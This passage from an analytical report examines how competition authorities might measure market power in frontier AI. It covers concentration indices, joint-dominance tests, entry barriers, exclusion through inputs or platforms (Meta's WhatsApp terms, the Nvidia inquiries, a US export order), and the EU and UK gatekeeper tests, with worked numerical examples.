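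They then treated each company's share of all relationships as if it were a market share:

| Type of relationship | Companies | Held by the top 10% of companies | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2,020 | 73% | 120 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 260 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 360 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 86% | 540 |
| All types | 3,677 | 80% | 200 |

The order of the layers is plausible because few companies make chips and many invest. But the HHI figures should not be compared with legal thresholds. As the compilers warn, they are based on counts of relationships, not market strength. Each relationship also has two parties, so even a company that took part in all of them would have only half of the total, and with many partners its market's HHI would be about 2,500. The top 10% is also a large group, with 74 companies in compute and hardware.

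The compilers conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The top 10%'s share has trended upward, but the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI has also trended upward, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small companies join a network that a fairly large group of leaders dominates.

The map is more useful for finding ties than for measuring concentration. It links Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months and Google and Anthropic in 44. It also shows chains that a list of shareholders would miss. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42, G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. An analyst could use such a chain to decide which contracts to read, though it doesn't show that any company in it controls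 another.

A program that grouped companies by how often documents connected them put OpenAI in a cluster with Microsoft, Oracle and AMD, and Anthropic in another with Amazon. A cluster is not necessarily a single competitor, because the grouping did not account for who makes each company's decisions, and 55% of all links run between clusters.

### Whether the leading developers act together

Counting linked firms as independent can understate concentration, while adding up the shares of firms that compete can overstate it. The top four sellers account for 81% of model access, which exceeds both the 60% and 65% group thresholds, but sellers' behaviour can vary widely between markets with a high four-firm concentration ratio (CR4).

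In a simple example, four identical firms each have a cost of 40 a unit, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units they make. If each firm chooses its own output, each makes 12 units and the price is 52. If they agree to act as a monopolist, each makes 7.5 units and the price is 70. CR4 is 100% and the HHI is 2,500 in both cases.

Canada's test for joint dominance looks for the difference. Under its 2019 guidelines, the Competition Bureau considers three sources of competition:

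1. Existing rivals outside the group, and whether they could defeat a price rise.
2. Potential entrants, and whether they could do the same.
3. Competition inside the group, if the first two are too weak.

If all three are weak, the group may be jointly dominant. Similar conduct is not enough on its own. Evidence of coordination helps explain why firms do not compete, but the Competition Bureau does not need it if other evidence shows that they do not compete. Under its 2001 guidelines, the Bureau required some sign of coordination beyond each firm knowingly following the others, and it also considered whether large customers could resist the group's market power. Under the current test, a group can be jointly dominant even if its members have never agreed on anything.

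Suppose a complaint named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that competition from other developers limits what the three can charge for ordinary work, although few American businesses buy through such platforms. That competition is weaker for the hardest work because the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

Very rich companies can enter the market, as xAI's rise showed. But an entrant without its own data centres would have to rent compute from companies that own parts of OpenAI or Anthropic, and those companies might prefer to serve the developers they have invested in. Existing rivals would probably defeat a price rise on ordinary work, but one on frontier work might last long enough to be profitable.

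The case for joint dominance is weakest at the third step. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly, frontier versions soon lose revenue to rivals' newer models, and OpenAI's estimated share of model access nearly halved in three years. The Competition Bureau gives less weight to high shares when firms regularly overtake one another with new technology. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate its own research, a fear that firms comfortably sharing a monopoly would have little reason to hold.

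Developers could still coordinate in future, and some conditions for it exist. They publish their list prices, so each can see at once when another cuts its prices. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms across the platforms they run. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. Firms could coordinate through these channels, but no public evidence shows that the developers have used them to fix prices.

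An agreement would also be hard to keep. In the four-firm example, each firm earns 225 when all four limit their output. A firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep to it can make 18.75 units and earn about 352. The others could easily detect cheating on price but not cheating on research, because outsiders rarely know what a developer is training.

Price evidence could still miss the coordination that matters most for frontier capability. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. If the leading developers agreed to delay their strongest models for safety reasons, prices for products already on sale could still fall. Such an agreement might be good for the public, but it would also give the group joint control over when anyone else could use those models. To detect it, an authority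 would have to compare when developers finished their models with when they released them.

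## Checking the result against evidence that shares leave out

A developer's high share may last only until a rival's next release, and a company with no share of a market may still decide who can compete in it. The Competition Bureau therefore treats a high share as usually necessary, but not sufficient, for a finding of substantial market power. Its 2019 guidelines also cover how long shares last, barriers to entry, direct evidence of power and the ability to exclude rivals. Evidence on durability and entry mostly helps identify high shares that overstate a company's power, and evidence of refusals and exclusion can reveal power that shares don't reflect.

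### How long shares last

Frontier developers often overtake one another, which the Competition Bureau treats as a reason to give less weight to a high share. But each firm's share can change quickly while the same few firms together hold the whole market.

One measure of turnover adds up how much each firm's share changed, ignoring the direction, and divides by two:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_{i,\text{end}} - s_{i,\text{start}}|$$

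Suppose four firms start with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Two years later, either they have swapped places or newcomers have taken 40% of the market from them:

| | Start | Places swapped | Newcomers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original firms' shares (%) | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 24, 18, 12, 6 |
| Newcomers' shares (%) | None | None | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Turnover | | 40 points | 40 points |
| CR4 | 100% | 100% | 64% |
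| HHI | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,480 |

Turnover is the same in both cases, but only the second market has opened up.

The estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* fall between these cases. OpenAI lost 31 points between early 2023 and early 2026, while CR4 fell by only 14. So the second, third and fourth largest sellers together gained 17 points, more than half of what OpenAI lost, though the companies in those places may have changed. Some newcomers did enter the market, including xAI and several Chinese developers. These quick changes are good evidence that no seller can keep prices high for long, but weak evidence that many companies could reach the frontier.

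Averages can also hide short periods of control. Suppose three developers take turns having the best model, each for four months a year. The leader makes 70% of sales for the hardest work and the other two make 15% each. Each developer averages 33% over the year, just below a 35% threshold, and the HHI based on those averages is 3,333. On any given day, though, the HHI is 5,350 and most customers with the hardest work rely on one supplier. Four months is too short to profit much from high prices, but it may be long enough to matter if the leader withholds a dangerous or valuable capability. An analyst should therefore record the highest share and how long it lasted, as well as the average.

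### Barriers to entry

A firm with a large share has little power if a price rise would quickly attract new competitors. The Competition Bureau asks whether entry would be timely, likely, and large enough to keep the firm from sustaining its use of market power. It looks for economies of scale, regulation, network effects, scarce inputs, and costs that a failed entrant could not recover. It also considers how mature the market is, because an entrant in a growing market can find customers without taking them from competitors.

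Frontier AI is growing fast, which helps entrants, but most of the other factors count against them. In a December 2025 decision, Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), named computing power, large, high-quality datasets and specialized staff as significant barriers to developing AI systems. A failed entrant would lose what it spent on training, but not necessarily what it spent on chips. SpaceX, for example, recovered some of the cost of Colossus 1 by leasing it to Anthropic.

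Even high margins may not attract an entrant, because prices could fall once it arrives. Let $F$ be its yearly spending on research and training, $R$ the market's yearly revenue and $m$ the margin over running costs. To break even, it needs a share of at least

$$s = \frac{F}{mR}$$

Suppose $F$ is $2 billion and customers spend $40 billion a year at $10 a unit, of which $4 is the cost of running the model. The margin is 60%, so the entrant needs 8.3% of the market to break even. If its arrival pushes the price down to $8 and total use stays the same, revenue falls to $32 billion, the margin falls to 50%, and the entrant needs 12.5%. A company that expects to win 10% would stay out, even though it would make a profit at today's prices.

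Entry is easier for companies that build products on other developers' models. AGCM describes two such assistants, Luzia from the Spanish company Factoría Elcano and Poke from the US start-up Interaction. They give consumers more choice but do not increase the number of companies that can train a frontier model.

How quickly a competitor must enter depends on the harm. xAI took about 17 months to reach the top three. Entry that fast might discourage a developer from raising prices for several years, but it wouldn't help someone who needed a withheld capability within three months.

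### Prices, margins and rationing

Direct evidence is hard to interpret because margins over running costs also have to cover training. In the last example, a developer with a 60% margin would lose $1 a unit if research and training added $7 to the cost of each unit. OpenAI told AGCM that AI differs from search engines and social media because each additional user is also expensive to serve. High margins over running costs are therefore less likely in AI than in most online services.

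Rationing may also be a sign of market power, since a monopolist may hold back supply it could produce, but a developer may ration simply because it is short of chips. Anthropic's usage limits in early 2026 look like the result of a shortage, because the company raised them after renting more compute. Idle chips would have suggested that it was withholding supply, as would stricter limits for customers who compete with it than for similar customers who do not.

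Refusals to supply are often easier to interpret because an authority can compare the terms before and after the refusal. A high enough fee can have the same effect as a refusal, which became an issue in the WhatsApp case.

### The ability to exclude

Under the 2019 guidelines, a firm outside a market can control it through rules that competitors must follow or through an input they need. In 2016 the Competition Tribunal found that the Toronto Real Estate Board, a trade association that sold no brokerage services, controlled the local market for those services through its rules on how brokers could use home sales data. A table of brokers' market shares would not have included the board.

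When a firm supplies an input to competitors, the Competition Bureau asks whether they need it to compete effectively and whether acceptable substitutes exist. If they need it and have no substitute, the supplier has substantial market power over them, and there is no need to calculate its share of a separate market for the input. When a firm sets rules for competitors, the Bureau asks whether they follow the rules or whether the firm could enforce them. A developer can enforce its API terms by closing a user's account, but it can do much less about model weights that people have already downloaded.

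A simple calculation shows how badly a refusal would hurt. If a developer gets a fraction $w$ of its compute from one supplier and could replace a fraction $r$ of that in time, the refusal costs it

$$w(1-r)$$

of its compute. Suppose a cloud company owns 12% of the world's AI chips but supplies 60% of one developer's compute, and the developer could replace a quarter of that within three months. It would lose 45% of its compute. The cloud company would be far below every threshold for a single firm, yet it could stop that developer's next training run.

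The same calculation can show that a large supplier has little market power. If the developer could replace 90% of the supply, a refusal would leave it only 6% short. The Bureau also considers whether a customer can resist, for example by making the input itself, as Google does with some of its chips.

### Meta's terms for rival assistants on WhatsApp

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar companies from using WhatsApp's business interface to offer general-purpose AI assistants. Assistants already on WhatsApp had until January 15, 2026 to leave, after which only Meta AI would remain. These included ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Luzia, according to a November 2025 decision by the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM, 2025). In December, the authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms (*A576*, 2025).

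Meta let rival chatbots back on WhatsApp on March 4, 2026, but charged them a fee. The European Commission took the preliminary view that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, so in June it ordered Meta to restore free access. The order can last until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free what many European businesses pay for.

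AGCM used market shares mainly to show that Meta was dominant in messaging. It put WhatsApp at 40% to 50% of monthly users of messaging apps in the EU and Messenger, which Meta also owns, at 20% to 30%. Together they had 60% to 70%. The estimate is rough, because AGCM assumed that each of the other apps had the same proportion of its worldwide users in the EU as WhatsApp. But AGCM's conclusion also relied on WhatsApp's reach, which was 60% to 80% of the EU's population, and on people's reluctance to leave an app that their friends use. Reach is higher than market share here because many people use several apps, and it is more useful for judging how many potential users a rival would lose.

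Meta argued that Meta AI was a small part of the market for AI assistants and that ChatGPT and Gemini generated 98% of web traffic to AI chatbots. However, more than half of the prompts to Meta AI came through WhatsApp, which web traffic doesn't count. Meta also calculated that its ban affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts in the EU. That figure is a poor measure of the ban's effect on competition because it counts ChatGPT's account the same as a restaurant's.

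Lawyers disagree about how much the Commission must prove in its main case. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* predicts that the decision will depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive, and on whether losing access eliminates effective competition. The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in its February 2025 Android Auto judgment, holding that a dominant firm can commit an abuse by refusing access to a platform it developed for other companies to use, even if those companies could manage without it. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, by escadas, argues that WhatsApp's business interface is such a platform.

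The answer matters because ChatGPT does not need WhatsApp to survive. OpenAI says it had only a few million weekly users there. Small entrants without an established app or website have a stronger case that they need WhatsApp, though Meta argues that even Luzia's users mostly use Luzia's own app. The Android Auto rule seems to fit better, because Meta had opened the interface to outside companies and assistants were already using it.

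MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full text of the order rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need access and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The Commission's main investigation has no legal deadline. The AGCM set December 31, 2026 as the date for finishing its own case.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

Nvidia's share of AI chips is high enough to pass most thresholds, but the known cases against it have depended largely on other evidence. In December 2024 the European Commission considered Nvidia probably dominant in graphics processors for data centres. It still let Nvidia buy Run:ai, whose software divides such processors among computing jobs, because Run:ai had no significant position of its own and customers had other software that worked with Nvidia's chips. The deal fell below the EU's usual turnover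 thresholds, and the Commission reviewed it only because Italy referred it.

China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. The case concerned conditions the regulator had attached to Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020. An authority has to prove a breach of such conditions by comparing the company's conduct with its promises, whatever its current market share. On November 1, 2025, after talks between the two governments, the White House announced that China would take steps to end its investigations of US chip companies.

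Nvidia has also told investors that authorities in the EU, the United States, the UK, China and South Korea asked about its sales, its deals with model developers and how it allocates scarce chips. These were requests for information, not findings. Allocation matters because in a shortage Nvidia could favour some developers without changing its price or its total sales. To detect this, an authority would need to compare what each customer ordered with what it received and when.

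### A government order that withdrew two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department sells no models, so its market share is zero, but it controlled access to two of the most capable systems for 19 days.

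Annual figures would barely register such an order. If a developer made half of its revenue from two models and lost all of it for 19 days, its yearly revenue would fall by

$$0.5 \times \frac{19}{365} \approx 2.6\%$$

A customer who needed those models in June would have had none of them. Daily figures could show where such customers went. If most moved to one rival and later returned, that rival is probably the closest substitute. If many stopped work, the models had no good substitute for some tasks. These results would be uncertain, because customers who expect a model back soon may wait instead of switching.

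Competition law is of little help here, since the government was using its own legal powers and not selling anything. An assessment of who can withhold frontier capability should therefore list both a developer's commercial suppliers and the governments with power over the developer or its chips.

### Tests that rely less on shares

The UK can regulate some large digital companies before anyone has proved an abuse. Under an Act of 2024, the CMA may give a company strategic market status in a digital activity if:

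- it has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity,
- it has a position of strategic significance, for instance because many businesses rely on the activity or because it could extend its power to other activities, and
- its group has turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

The test considers dependence and leverage directly, which suits cases like WhatsApp. Shares remain part of the evidence. When the CMA gave Google this status for general search in October 2025, Google handled more than 90% of searches in the UK. The designation covered Google's AI summaries in search but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA must also look at least five years ahead to judge whether power is entrenched, which is very difficult when leads in AI last months. A developer with a powerful unreleased model might also fail the turnover test.

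The EU's Digital Markets Act relies more on size. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper, meaning that businesses depend on it to reach their customers, if it passes three tests:

- **Financial size:** turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states.
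- **Users:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for a listed service.
- **Durability:** those user numbers in each of the last three years.

The Digital Markets Act's threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population and doesn't depend on market share, so several competitors can pass it at once. It is also quick to check because nobody has to define a price test. But the Act covers virtual assistants and cloud computing, not chips or model training. Even if an assistant gained 100 million users in its first year, the Act's presumption would not apply for another two years.

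The size tests are only a starting point. AGCM notes that Apple's iMessage met all three, yet the Commission decided in February 2024 that the gatekeeper rules should not apply to it. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were gatekeepers even though they had not met the tests.

Researchers have proposed a broader measure, the AI Power Disparity Index, to track power among groups such as technology companies, governments and civil society. It is based on the idea that one party has power over another if it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. The index would combine each group's resources, the ways it can use them, the behaviour it can affect and how likely others are to comply. A panel of experts would choose the indicators over several rounds of surveys and discussion.

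An index that combines groups' resources with their ways of using them could capture a government's power over a developer, which market shares cannot. But nobody has yet calculated this index, and the result would depend on the weights. Suppose cloud companies score 80 for resources and 20 for ways of using them, while model developers score 50 for both. With equal weights, the two groups tie at 50. If resources count for 70%, cloud companies lead by 62 to 50, but if resources count for 30%, they trail by 38 to 50. The index would also score groups rather than individual companies, so it could not show which developer leads.

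Its most serious weakness for frontier AI is that it would measure power that groups exercise, but not power they hold without using. A developer that could withhold a unique model but has not done so might score nothing for that ability. Separate scores for each kind of power, including unused power, would be more informative than one total.

### A record for the assessor, and common errors

An assessor who writes down each choice makes it easier for others to see why two shares differ. This record uses OpenAI's estimated share of model access as an example:

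| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The kind of control at issue | Can OpenAI raise the price of access? |
| Market | Products and area | General-purpose models worldwide, open-weight ones included |
| Unit | What the share counts | Proxies for sales |
| Denominator | Whose output makes up 100% | Probably only the best-known developers |
| Date | Period covered | Early 2026 |
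| Threshold | The mark and what it triggers | 35%, Canada's 2001 screen: further questions |
| Ties | Owners, funders, suppliers, resellers | Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025 and sells OpenAI's models |
| Range of results | Shares under other plausible choices | 27% to 39%, depending on the market's boundary |
| Durability | Changes, and who gained | 65% in early 2023; other leading sellers took over half of the loss |
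| Entry | Who could enter, and how soon | Very rich companies, in a year or two |
| Direct evidence | Prices, margins, rationing, refusals | Falling prices for a given capability |
| Exclusion | Who could cut off whom | Cloud companies could cut off rented chips |
| Left out | Activity outside the count | Unreleased models and internal use |
| Result | What the evidence supports | Further questions, but no finding of dominance |

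The errors to look for are:

| Error | Typical cause | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A new model briefly takes most sales | Its share falls when rivals release their next models |
| False alarm | The market is too narrow | Adding the closest substitute takes the share well below the threshold |
| False alarm | Free or repeated text inflates a token count | The firm's share of revenue is much lower |
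| False alarm | The analyst adds up well-known firms that compete hard | Members keep cutting prices and taking one another's customers |
| Miss | A developer keeps its best model for itself | Its research compute is large compared with its sales |
| Miss | A supplier sells no models but controls an input | Developers could not replace its supply in time |
| Miss | A platform owner shuts out rival assistants | New terms or fees apply to rivals but not to its own assistant |
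| Miss | A yearly or overall average hides dependence | One developer has most sales for a task, or for a few months |
| Miss | A government restricts a model | The model disappears from sale although demand has not fallen |
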